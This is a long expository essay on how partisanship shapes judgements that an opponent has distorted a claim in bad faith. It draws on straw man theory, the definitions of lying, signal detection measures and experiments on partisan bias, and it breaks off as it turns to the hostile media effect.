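# Why people see bad faith in their opponents: bias in judging whether someone is distorting a claim

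## What does it mean to say that someone is distorting a claim in bad faith?

To accuse someone of bad faith is to say that they have a hidden aim while appearing to argue sincerely. The accusation is often about how one person has restated another's claim. For example, a politician sums up a rival's tax plan, or one spouse tells the other "so you're saying I never help", and the person whose view was restated concludes that the summary is wrong on purpose. Sometimes it is, but often the speaker has misunderstood the claim, knows different facts or simply disagrees.

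Philosophers of argument have worked out what counts as misrepresenting a view. Psychologists and political scientists have studied why partisans, meaning people who have taken a side in any dispute, judge opponents differently from allies. One influential idea, naive realism, is that people assume they see the world as it is and expect reasonable people with the same facts to agree. Few experiments test judgements of bad faith directly. Researchers more often measure related judgements, such as whether people find an argument sound or a news report slanted, and many studies of political partisans use Americans recruited online. It therefore helps to define exactly what the accusation means before asking how well people make it.

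### Three judgements in one accusation

The accuser has to decide what the original claim was, whether the restatement departs from it, and, if so, why. A departure is a distortion whether or not anyone intended it.

A libel case shows how much these judgements can differ. In 1983 *The New Yorker* published Janet Malcolm's article about Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst whom the Sigmund Freud Archives had dismissed. Masson sued over passages that Malcolm had presented as quotations. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court compared the printed quotations with more than forty hours of taped interviews. The article quoted Masson likening himself to an "intellectual gigolo" whom the senior analysts enjoyed in private but would not take out in public, while on tape he said they felt he was "a private asset but a public liability" and much too junior to be seen with.

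The tapes settled much of what Masson had said, though Malcolm maintained that she had also interviewed him off tape. The justices held that an altered quotation counted as false only if the alteration materially changed the meaning, and they found that five of the six disputed passages differed enough for a jury to consider. They left it to a trial to decide whether Malcolm had altered them knowingly or recklessly, so that question was still open more than seven years after publication, even with a taped record that few quarrels have.

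Most accusers have much less evidence, even about the original claim. In *The straw man fallacy* (1996), the philosopher Douglas Walton treats a person's position as a set of commitments, meaning the propositions they have taken on by what they said in the conversation. Commitment in this sense "is not a psychological notion", so nobody has to guess what the speaker privately thinks. The evidence is the speaker's exact words in context, with their qualifications. A speaker who is present has special authority to say what their position is now, but their earlier words still bind them. If the speaker is absent, Walton wants the judge to read charitably and give the benefit of the doubt where readings compete. If the record is too thin, the verdict should stay conditional.

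Someone who doesn't check what a person actually said can end up accusing an accurate critic of lying. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) describes a television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's having raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. The blogger Jim Hoft then wrote that Stahl "was not being honest", because tax rates were far lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. That claim about rates is more defensible than Cantor's, but Cantor had not made it. Aikin and Casey call improving someone's argument beyond what they said an "iron man". Here it made Stahl's fair question look like a smear. *Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) makes the general point that people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation.

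### Straw men

Walton defines a straw man as misrepresenting someone's commitments in order to refute that person's argument, which is narrower than the common use of the term for any distorted restatement. He borrows three conditions from Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. The critic attributes a position to someone, that person actually holds a different one, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though the person held it. In Walton's example, Bob takes a moderate environmentalist position on pollution. Arlene replies that people like Bob want the planet as it was hundreds of years ago, which would commit him to abolishing private property and industry.

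All three conditions matter. Someone who claims that Einstein proved morality is relative has misrepresented him, but has not built a straw man, because they are using him to support their own view.

Aikin and Casey widen the definition of a straw man to cover three forms. The representational straw man is the standard kind, in which the critic distorts the opponent's view. For example, Philo reports that many people want a philosophers' association to amend its job-interview system, and Sophia answers that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable. In a weak man, the critic refutes the opponent's weakest actual argument and implies that the rest are refuted too. Aikin and Casey's example is a critic of local food who shows that it saves little fuel and then dismisses the whole movement, though its supporters also cite fertiliser use and local farm economies. A hollow man is a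 position that the critic invents and attributes to a vague opponent, often with the phrase "some say".

A critic can build a weak man out of accurate quotations, so checking each quotation won't reveal the distortion. The judge has to know the opponent's other arguments well enough to see that the critic chose the worst. A hollow man has no original to compare with, so the judge must find out whether anybody holds the view, which may be hard. A public opinion researcher writing at the economics site Econlib (2015) argued that someone who makes a straw man charge about a group should compare the alleged popularity of the silly view with its measured popularity. Silly views are often very popular. The same writer reported never having heard, before studying economics at seventeen, that a minimum wage might have any downside. Someone who talks mostly to the thoughtful members of their own side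 could easily mistake an accurate report of what the other members think for an invention.

Attributing a claim to a group raises a further problem, which the logician Augustus De Morgan noticed in 1847 and Walton revives. A critic can accurately quote one premise from some members of a party and another premise from other members, draw the conclusion, and attribute it to the whole party. Every member may reject that conclusion, because each rejects one of the premises.

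A straw man in any of these forms can be an honest mistake. Walton's phrase "in order to refute" describes what every critic is trying to do, including one who has sincerely misunderstood the view. Oswald and Lewiński, in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (2014), add that whether the speaker meant to mislead has no bearing on how listeners process the fallacy. If they are right, the effect on an audience is poor evidence of what the speaker intended. A critic can also exaggerate openly and harmlessly, as in Aikin and Casey's example of a music teacher who tells a student that their playing sounds like a tortured cat. Aikin and Casey think the fallacy lies in using the distortion to end the argument too early and make the opponent look incompetent.

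### Falsehoods, lies and bad faith

A restatement can differ from the original claim for at least five reasons. The original may have been ambiguous. The person restating it may have been careless, had different information, or had a bias they did not notice. Or they may have changed the claim on purpose, and only this last case is bad faith.

The falsehood of a claim is, by itself, weak evidence of intent to deceive. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A leader who sincerely but mistakenly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to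 be elsewhere, and the comrade turns out to be there. On this definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true.

Misleading someone with a true statement, which some philosophers call paltering, is a separate case. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went on a date with him last night.

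A listener who misremembers a speech and reports it wrongly has made a false statement, but not in bad faith. Someone who attributes to a speaker a claim they believe the speaker never made is lying, and is therefore acting in bad faith. A critic who quotes one genuine sentence, knowing that the next one reverses its meaning, is also acting in bad faith, because they are misleading people with an accurate quotation. An accusation of bad faith can therefore be correct even when no one has lied.

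Bad faith is also different from hostility. Zack Davis points out in *Assume Bad Faith* (2023) that a uniformed soldier who shoots at the enemy acts in good faith, because the uniform makes the intention clear, while a soldier who waves a white flag and then fires acts in bad faith. Similarly, an opponent who openly despises a proposal but describes it accurately is arguing in good faith.

Writers disagree about whether bad faith has to be deliberate. On Davis's broad definition, a person is in bad faith whenever their apparent reasons differ from their real ones, which he says is true of most people most of the time. He thinks the line between bias and deception matters less than people suppose, because if someone tells you a green apple is red, you end up with the same false belief whether they lied or were wearing rose-coloured glasses. But a contributor to an online forum collected dictionary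 entries, legal definitions and stock examples in *“Bad faith” means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs*, and concluded that ordinary usage requires intent. People speak of good-faith mistakes, for example, and of negotiating in good faith while wanting the best deal for themselves. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, draw a similar distinction in the theory of argument, based on the conditions a speech act of arguing has to meet.

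The narrower meaning is better for judging accusations. Davis is right that someone who only wants to know how far to trust a report can treat a biased source and a lying one much alike, but an accusation also assigns blame and often ends the conversation. Davis also concedes that a merely biased person will often give way to a good enough counterargument, while a conscious liar will keep lying until exposed in front of an audience with power over them.

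Someone acts in bad faith if they know that a statement is untrue, or that it will mislead, and make it anyway, even if deception is not their ultimate goal. One commenter on the forum post observed, plausibly, that liars seldom deceive for its own sake; a child who denies taking a biscuit is trying to stay out of trouble. The child is still acting in bad faith. No definition cleanly classifies people who half know that a statement is untrue or misleading and avoid finding out.

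### One exchange, several honest readings

Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, wrote thirty short political exchanges for an experiment with twenty left-leaning volunteers. In twenty of the exchanges, the second speaker replies with a straw man that changes the scope of the first speaker's claim, so that "some" becomes "everyone", "sometimes" becomes "always", or one specific thing replaces another. Some are easy to spot, as when one speaker objects to mandatory military service in Europe and the other asks who will protect people in a war if all military service is abolished. The volunteers mentioned the distortions less than half the time when explaining their ratings.

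The refugee exchange is harder. Person A thinks "we should be doing more to help refugees fleeing war and persecution" and calls for solidarity and compassion. Person B answers that "we can't just let anyone and everyone into the country" without proper background checks, and puts citizens and national security first.

Strictly speaking, A claimed only that more help is due, which could mean money for camps abroad, legal aid, or admitting more people. The researchers' own materials show how easily a reader can assume a more specific meaning. To test memory, the researchers wrote one question with the distorted scope, asking whether A believes in open borders for everyone. They wrote another that was meant to keep A's original scope, but it asks whether A believes in open borders for refugees, even though A never mentioned borders.

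Honest readers can disagree about whether B's reply departs from A's claim. One may take B to be answering A, and so to be attributing to A the view that anybody should come in unchecked, which would be a straw man. Another may notice that B never says "you want" and read the reply as stating a limit, such as "help them, but keep the checks". On that reading, the straw man charge fails on Johnson and Blair's first condition, because B has attributed nothing to A. A third may think that more help means more admissions in practice, which would strain the checks, and so take B to be pointing out a consequence of A's claim. That reader could be quite wrong about asylum policy without having misunderstood A. The straw man reading is probably the most natural, since people expect a reply to bear on what came before it, but it is far from certain.

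If B did distort A's claim, there are several possible reasons. The vagueness of "help" would be enough to explain it. B may have skimmed what A wrote, or may have spent the week arguing with people who really do want open borders. B may dislike A's side so much that any plea for refugees sounds like the extreme version, without noticing it. Or B may know that A asked for something modest, and prefer an easier target. B's words would be the same in all five cases. Nobody can ask B which explanation is right, because the researchers invented both speakers. They changed the scope of the claim in the reply on purpose, but that does not give B a motive.

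### Two kinds of error

Someone judging restatements of a claim can make a false accusation, by calling a faithful restatement distorted, or miss a distortion, by accepting a distorted one as faithful. A stricter judge misses fewer distortions but makes more false accusations, and a more lenient judge does the opposite. Reducing both errors at once requires getting better at telling faithful restatements from distorted ones.

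Signal detection theory is the standard method for separating a judge's strictness from their skill. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener had heard a faint tone, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes its use wherever people decide on noisy evidence, including in criminal trials. Under this theory, each restatement of a claim gives the judge an impression of how far it is from the original. Distorted restatements seem further off on average, but the impressions they give overlap with those from faithful ones. The judge sets a threshold, the amount of evidence needed for a verdict, and flags any restatement above it. Sensitivity is how well the judge tells distorted restatements from faithful ones, which depends on how far apart the two sets of impressions are.

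Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual measures. Let H be the share of distorted restatements that the judge flags, and F the share of faithful ones. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, counted in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. Then:

- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
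- threshold, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two apart. A c of 0 means the judge leans neither way, and a positive c means the judge leans towards not flagging.

The numbers below are invented. A judge reads 100 distorted and 100 faithful restatements by opponents, and the same numbers by allies.

| Invented example | Opponents | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted restatements flagged, of 100 | 70 | 50 |
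| Faithful restatements flagged, of 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | 0.52 |

For opponents, d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, which comes to 1.05 with unrounded values, and c is 0 because the two terms cancel. For allies, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.15) is about −1.04, so d′ is 1.04 and c is half of that, 0.52. The judge is almost equally good at spotting distortion on either side, but requires about half a standard deviation more evidence before flagging an ally.

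An experimenter who had shown this judge only distorted restatements would have seen 70 flags against 50 and might have concluded that people scrutinise opponents more skilfully. That would have been a mistake, because the judge also flags twice as many faithful restatements when they come from opponents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common error. However, the measures separate skill from strictness cleanly only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that simple yes-or-no answers cannot show whether they do.

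A threshold of 0 is not necessarily the fair one. Courts deliberately move theirs, and the justices in Masson's case required "clear and convincing evidence" that Malcolm had acted with knowledge or recklessness. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which different definitions of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell guilty from innocent defendants. Someone who believes that opponents distort claims more often than allies has a reason to require less evidence against them, but whether that is justified depends on whether the belief is accurate.

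To accuse someone of bad faith is to say that they distorted a claim deliberately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge flags 100 restatements by opponents as distorted, and 70 of them are. If one in five of the opponents' distorted restatements was deliberate, and the judge catches deliberate and accidental distortions at the same rate, only 14 of the flagged restatements were deliberate. If the judge calls every flagged opponent dishonest, 86 of the 100 accusations are false, even though the judge was right about the distortion in 70 cases. Experimenters can score judgements about distortion because they can write a distorted sentence themselves and know that it is distorted. To score judgements about motive, they would need real speakers whose intentions they knew, which helps explain why so few studies have tried.

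## Can people tell when a claim has been distorted, and does taking a side change that?

People with no stake in a dispute can usually tell a distorted restatement from a faithful one when asked to compare it with the original. It is much less clear how often they notice distortions without prompting, or whether they notice more when the speaker is an opponent. Taking a side strongly affects how good an argument seems, but its effect on spotting distortions is harder to find, partly because researchers have hardly looked for it.

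### Readers with no stake

Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, used disputes about where to donate money, because people change their minds about charities fairly readily and the topic avoids party politics. Each reader saw six written exchanges in which Speaker A gave two arguments for one of two charities and Speaker B then argued for the other. Some exchanges compared a charity that helps an identifiable victim with one whose beneficiaries can't be identified, or a charity with low overheads with one that achieves more per dollar. Before making the new argument, B restated A's case accurately, restated it inaccurately, or did not restate it. B's own argument was the same in all three versions, and the accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words.

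Younis first checked that readers could tell distorted restatements from faithful ones. In this pre-test, 81 English speakers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated from 1 to 7 how accurately B had represented A. Distorted restatements averaged 2.54 and faithful ones 4.88.

That is a wide gap, so these readers were not easily fooled. But they were surer that the distorted restatements were unfaithful than that the faithful ones were accurate. On a scale with a midpoint of 4, meaning "undecided", faithful restatements scored less than one point above the midpoint, while distorted ones scored almost a point and a half below it. Averages can't show how many readers would have accused B of distorting A when B had not, but the modest scores for faithful restatements suggest that some had doubts. Perhaps any short paraphrase leaves out something that a reader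 thinks important.

Readers also knew from the question what to look for, which seldom happens in ordinary arguments. Younis left it out of the main experiments because it might have revealed their purpose or changed how people read. Those experiments therefore show how distortion changes people's opinion of the speaker, but not how many people noticed the distortion.

Younis ran three of these experiments, with 200 new participants each. In the experiment on trust, readers rated B on six scales, including dishonest to honest, insincere to sincere, and biased to unbiased. B scored 0.39 points lower out of 7 after distorting A's case than after restating it faithfully, and 0.35 points lower than after not restating it at all. When Younis asked other readers how reasonable B's response was, the differences were larger, at 0.74 and 0.67 points.

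The remaining 200 people said how much they agreed with each speaker, how persuasive they found the arguments, and which charity they would choose. Younis had predicted that distorting A's case would make B less persuasive, but found no significant difference on any of these measures. Younis suggests that readers judged how fairly B had behaved separately from how good B's own argument was, which seems sensible because that argument never changed.

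The trust scores are the closest these experiments come to measuring judgements of bad faith, and those judgements were quite mild. A speaker who restated nothing averaged about 4.7, so a speaker who distorted A's case scored about 4.4, still on the trustworthy side of the midpoint. Readers in the pre-test had called the same restatements inaccurate, yet readers in the trust experiment did not, on average, treat the speaker as dishonest. They may have blamed the error on carelessness, or missed it. The scale averages all six pairs, so there is no separate score for honesty.

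The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends restating an opponent's view so clearly and fairly that the opponent would find no fault with the summary. In these experiments, B did no better by doing this than by ignoring A's case. Younis points out that Dennett's advice is mainly about winning over the person whose view is being restated, whereas these readers were bystanders. The difference also matters for accusations of bad faith, because the accuser is often the person whose words are in dispute. That person knows better than a bystander what they meant, but also has more reason to take offence.

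### Attention and wording

How well a straw man persuades people seems to depend on how closely they are reading. Younis describes two earlier experiments from *The persuasiveness of the straw man rhetorical technique* (Bizer, Kozak and Holterman, 2009). Participants read statements by two fictional candidates for public office and chose between them. One candidate's statement either did or did not contain a straw man. Overall, the straw man made no difference. It helped the candidate who used it when participants thought the election was in a distant state, but not when they thought it was in their own. Participants who liked to settle on an opinion quickly were also more easily persuaded.

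Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man appeals more to people who are not processing the message carefully. If that is right, having a stake could make people better at spotting distortion, because it gives them a reason to pay attention. But they measured participants' preferences without testing whether participants noticed the distortion, so they could only infer that the inattentive ones had missed it.

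Small changes in wording also affect how readily people accept a straw man. Schumann and colleagues (2019), working in French, found that people accepted one more readily when it followed the speaker's other sentence directly than when the word *puisque* (roughly "since") introduced it. *Puisque* often signals that the speaker is borrowing somebody else's reason, so it may prompt readers to ask whether that person really gave it. People were also more accepting when the straw man echoed something the opponent had said outright than when it echoed something the opponent had only implied.

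In a later experiment, reported in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022), 75 French speakers read forty short dialogues and rated on a six-point scale how far the second speaker agreed with the first speaker's reason. In one dialogue, Barbara says that young parents need more support because having a child brings heavy financial responsibilities. Alexandre proposes raising the family allowance, and adds either that parents are under economic pressure, which represents her reason fairly, or that it is only about the money, which is a straw man. Faithful versions averaged 4.65 and straw men 4.04. The word *puisque* also lowered the ratings, but only by about a tenth of a point. It made no difference whether Schumann asked about agreement or disagreement.

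Schumann takes this as evidence that people are not easily fooled, but it is weaker evidence than Younis's pre-test, because readers can recognise that Alexandre disagrees with Barbara without recognising that he has misrepresented her. Even the straw men scored above the middle of the agreement scale, so many readers must have thought Alexandre mostly agreed with Barbara, as can happen when a summary is sarcastic.

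### Judging one's own side and the other

Seremeta and colleagues recruited twenty left-wing volunteers, aged about 25 on average, from their personal networks. The volunteers had strong views on the topics they read about and a strong interest in politics, which the researchers wanted because it should make any bias easier to see. The researchers tested no right-wing volunteers because they had trouble finding them.

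The volunteers first read the thirty exchanges, twenty of which contained a straw man, at a fixed pace and answered a question about the content of each from memory. They then rated every argument from 1 to 10 at their own pace. They were asked to judge the quality of the reason and disregard their own views. Finally, an interviewer showed them their scores and asked them to explain each one.

Despite the instructions, replies from the volunteers' own side scored 3.66 points higher than replies from the other side. Replies with straw men scored 0.85 points lower than replies without them. The averages for each group show how unequal these two effects were:

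| Average rating out of 10 | Left-wing replies | Right-wing replies |
|---|---|---|
| With a straw man | 6.01 | 2.50 |
| Without a straw man | 7.09 | 3.12 |

A left-wing reply that misrepresented its opponent still scored almost three points higher than a right-wing reply that did not. The volunteers gave lower scores to replies with distortion on both sides. If anything, they lowered scores more for their own side, by about 1.1 points against 0.6, though the right-wing replies were already near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall. The replies with and without straw men were also different texts about different topics, so some of the 0.85-point difference between them may have nothing to do with distortion.

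When explaining their scores, the volunteers identified fewer than half of the straw men, with no significant difference between the two sides. The interviewer never asked about misrepresentation, so a volunteer could have noticed it and not said so. Seremeta and colleagues think that is unlikely for the right-wing replies, because the volunteers had given those replies low marks and had to justify the marks to another person. Pointing out a distortion would have been an easy way to do that. This is a good argument, and it counts against the idea that partisans search their opponents' words for distortions, since these volunteers mostly gave other reasons for disliking what they read.

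The memory test showed no reliable effect of side either. Volunteers made more mistakes when a question used the straw man's exaggerated version of a claim than when it used the original version, which might mean that the distortion had altered their memory of the claim. But the right answer was usually yes for questions in the original wording and no for exaggerated ones, so a habit of answering yes would produce the same pattern.

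With so few people, "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a large bias in either direction. By the researchers' estimate, the odds that volunteers would identify a straw man in one side's replies could be anywhere from a fifth of the odds for the other side's to almost double. Because every volunteer was on the left, the result provides no evidence about right-wing or moderate readers. The ratings also can't show how much of the 3.66-point gap came from the readers' politics and how much from the left-wing replies being better written. A group of right-wing volunteers reading the same texts would have helped separate the two.

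The interviews have another limitation that more volunteers wouldn't fix. Seremeta and colleagues reported how many straw men people identified, but not how many faithful replies they wrongly called distorted. Without both counts, nobody can separate the volunteers' ability to detect distortion from their readiness to call a reply distorted.

### Agreement and the quality of arguments

Larger experiments confirm that people rate arguments higher when they agree with the conclusion. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, asked Americans how much they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US. They then showed each person one argument about each claim and asked how good it was. The good arguments gave strong evidence for their conclusions, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity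 or tradition.

Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that people could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their existing beliefs affected their ratings roughly three times as much as quality did. The order of the tasks made no difference, so the result doesn't seem to come from reminding people of their opinions just before they read the arguments.

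The ratio of three depends heavily on what the researchers compared. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) put it at about 2.5 for an earlier experiment. In their own replication with 152 Americans, ratings on a six-point scale differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale and by 1.45 points between the best and worst kinds of argument, so belief mattered only about a third more. The belief figure compares the people who disagree most strongly, and the quality figure depends on how bad an argument the researchers chose to write. Worse arguments would probably have made quality count for more. In the abstract of *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann conclude more cautiously that beliefs play at least as large a role as quality.

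Their third experiment gives the most convincing evidence of bias, because it kept the text almost constant. The researchers wrote arguments that contradicted themselves. One said that abortion is safe and protects lives, then that it encourages people to see human life as disposable, and concluded that it should be legal. A right-leaning version used essentially the same sentences in another order, with the opposite conclusion. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics, and the two versions were too similar in quality to explain the difference. People also rated these muddled arguments above appeals to authority, which surprised the researchers, since the appeals were much easier to follow.

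The same pattern holds outside the United States. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on how they already felt about immigrants.

People with strong beliefs may still be able to judge arguments. In the replication with 152 people, the gap between ratings of good and bad arguments was about the same whether or not readers agreed with the conclusion. Their beliefs raised or lowered all the ratings together. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) found the same with 112 people in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*. Beliefs seem to shift the threshold for calling an argument good without changing how well people tell good arguments from bad ones.

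However, in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) converted the ratings into verdicts of strong or weak and applied signal detection theory. In that analysis, people with stronger beliefs about an argument were better at telling good arguments from bad. The result surprised the researchers, who thought the choice of statistical model might explain it. But it fits the suggestion from Bizer and colleagues that people read more closely when they care. So taking a side might improve people's skill a little, even while it makes them stricter with arguments they dislike.

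These experiments test how good people think an argument is, though, and a reply can be a good or bad argument whether or not it accurately represents the claim it answers. They also vary the argument's conclusion rather than the speaker.

### Calling a deception a lie

People judge the same statement in much the same way whichever party the politician belongs to. In one experiment, 400 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, read six interviews in which a fictional politician conveyed something false about a subject such as taxes or unemployment. Some participants were told the politician was a Democrat and others that he or she was a Republican. The politician either stated the falsehood outright or paltered, implying it with something literally true.

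Participants were more willing to call an outright falsehood a lie than to call a misleading truth one. They were also slightly more willing to say that a politician had lied when the politician belonged to the other party. This gap was statistically significant for misleading truths but not for outright lies, though the two gaps did not differ reliably. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 640 partisans, they found a small gap for both. People still tended to agree that deceivers from their own party had lied.

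Partisans could easily have defended their own politician's misleading truths by insisting that the politician had said nothing false, but they rarely did. The researchers had expected otherwise, because earlier research had suggested that bias grows when a case is ambiguous.

People's beliefs about their opponents were very different. The 640 participants also predicted how Democrats and Republicans in general would answer the same questions. Such predictions are called meta-perceptions, or beliefs about what another group thinks. The researchers expressed the predicted bias as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

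| Who was predicting | Whose bias | Misleading truths (d) | Outright lies (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 2.41 | 1.51 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.64 | 1.14 |
| Democrats | Democrats | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| Republicans | Republicans | 1.28 | 1.01 |

The actual gaps were all small. People in both parties greatly overestimated how much their opponents would excuse politicians from the opponents' own party and condemn those from the other. They also expected a good deal of this bias from their allies, so distrust of the other side explains only part of the error. Some of it looks like a general belief that everybody else is biased.

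Accusations of bad faith may depend more on how people expect their opponents to judge deception than on how the two sides actually judge it. Someone who expects opponents to cover for their own liars may hear an opponent's sincere defence of a colleague as one more excuse, even though the two would reach nearly the same verdict about an obvious deception.

The small gaps may not carry over to real politics. The politicians were fictional, so participants had no history with them, and either party might plausibly mislead people on the topics used. The researchers expected that famous politicians, or topics such as abortion and immigration, might produce different results. The stories also presented the politicians as deceivers, so participants had to work out much less than an accuser normally does.

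### Excusing a falsehood

A newspaper can show that a politician's claim was false, but it usually can't show whether the politician knew that. Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, built their experiments around this situation. They showed Americans a mock web page from *The Albuquerque Journal* reporting that Steve Wooley, a fictional state legislator, had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers. The article gave the evidence against the claim and said that Wooley had not returned calls asking for comment. Some participants read that he was a Democrat and others that he was a Republican.

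The first four studies had 1,839 participants after exclusions. On scales from −3 to +3, participants rated how likely the statement was to be true, how likely Wooley was to believe it regardless of its truth, and whether he was justified in making it.

On average, participants accepted that the claim was false but leaned slightly towards thinking that Wooley had believed it. In some of the studies, this lean was too small to be statistically reliable. Even so, participants did not generally assume that the politician was lying, although they had read that he ignored requests for comment.

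Wooley's party affected all three answers. The figures below are converted from Galak and Critcher's regression coefficients and show how much switching his party changed the answers of a fairly committed partisan, someone one standard deviation from neutral on the researchers' scale. The switch changed ratings of the claim's truth by about 1.2 points. It changed ratings of whether Wooley believed the claim by only about 0.3 points, after controlling for whether participants thought it was true, and ratings of whether he was justified by about 0.7 points, even after controlling for both other answers.

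Partisans did excuse their own side's falsehoods as honest mistakes, but this was the weakest of the three effects. It appeared in three of the paper's five sets of studies when the researchers controlled for whether people believed the claims, and in the other two only without that control. People mostly defended their own politician by doubting that the claim was false.

The effect on justification is harder to explain if partisans simply see different facts. Two people could agree that the claim was false, and about whether Wooley knew, and still disagree about how much it mattered. Galak and Critcher think loyalty is involved. They compared policy falsehoods, which support a party's position, with false stories that a politician told about his own past, and found that people were most lenient towards policy falsehoods from their own side. They argue that a false claim made on behalf of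 the party's programme damages a politician's general reputation for honesty but also shows supporters that the politician is working for them. If so, a partisan who defends an ally's false statement may have noticed that it was false but minded less.

A weakness of the design is that Wooley's party and the content of his claim changed together, because the claim always supported his party's side of the issue. A conservative who found a Republican's claim about immigration more believable than a Democrat's might have been responding to the claim rather than the party.

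### Does it depend on what people have to infer?

These results suggest that taking a side matters little when people already know a speaker meant to deceive, and matters more when they have to work out the speaker's intentions or the quality of an argument. The small party gap in verdicts on lies supports the first claim. The ratings of argument quality, for which people have no agreed standard, support part of the second.

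The studies used different scales, so dividing each gap by the length of its scale makes the gaps easier to compare. The comparison below omits the experiments on lies because their gaps are available only as small effects in standard deviations.

| What people judged | Gap due to side | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of a political reply (Seremeta and colleagues) | 3.66 of 9 points | 41% |
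| Quality of an argument (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues) | 1.95 of 5 points | 39% |
| Whether a claim that a newspaper called false was true (Galak and Critcher) | 1.2 of 6 points | 20% |
| Whether the politician was justified, allowing for views on truth and belief (Galak and Critcher) | 0.7 of 6 points | 11% |
| Whether the politician believed it, allowing for views on truth (Galak and Critcher) | 0.3 of 6 points | 5% |

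The percentages are only a rough guide. The 39% figure compares people at opposite ends of the belief scale, while Galak and Critcher's figures describe partisans who are only fairly committed, so the true difference is smaller than it looks.

Still, the bottom row is a problem for the simple reading that side matters only where people have something to infer. Participants had to infer Wooley's motive, yet side had little effect on their answers once they had made up their minds about the claim. Side also affected whether people thought he was justified, even after the researchers had allowed for their views about his knowledge. On the simple reading, that effect should have disappeared.

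The evidence better fits the view that taking a side has its largest effect on what people think is true and which arguments they find good, and that their views about motive follow from that. Someone who thinks Wooley's claim was correct will naturally think he believed it, and in Galak and Critcher's data, people who believed the claim were more likely to think he was sincere. Those participants were judging a claim about the world. In a quarrel over a restatement, the dispute is over what the first speaker meant, and partisans may well see that differently too. A reader who is sure that an ally asked for something modest will see distortion in a reply that another reader finds accurate, before either has thought about anyone's motives.

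The statistics can't prove this. Participants may have rated Wooley's claim as true because they wanted to protect him, so adjusting for their belief in the claim could hide some of the loyalty the researchers were trying to measure. Democrats and Republicans also know different things about politics, as *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* points out, which makes it hard to tell loyalty from knowledge unless researchers assign people to teams at random.

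The studies may also differ because of their topics. The experiments on lies used neutral subjects, while Galak and Critcher used immigration, the minimum wage and school vouchers. Sides might matter more on those issues just because people care more about them, regardless of what they have to infer about intentions. No study here varied the topic and the clarity of the motive separately, so it is impossible to say which made the difference.

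The missing experiment would show Democrats and Republicans the same claim and the same restatement of it, changing only the party of the person restating it. It would need faithful restatements as well as distorted ones, so that researchers could count false accusations. Some participants would read that the speaker had twisted the claim on purpose, and others would decide for themselves whether the speaker had done so. Younis's materials would need little more than a new topic and a party label on each speaker.

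## Why do both sides see the same report as slanted against them?

Reporters who cover a dispute have to restate both sides' claims and are supposed to favour neither. Partisans still accuse them of distortion, and the accusations often contradict each other. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) quotes two letters that *Time* magazine received about one article on Ronald Reagan's 1980 presidential campaign. One reader called the article "a slick hatchet job", while the other asked why the magazine hadn't simply endorsed Reagan.

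Partisans on opposite sides see the same coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Because both sides judge the same material, differences between their verdicts must come from the people judging.

### A football game

In November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in a rough football game. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left the field with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player broke his leg. The student newspapers disagreed about motives as well as fouls. Princeton's paper alleged a deliberate attempt to cripple Kazmaier, while Dartmouth's accused the Princeton coach of stirring up his players to retaliate.

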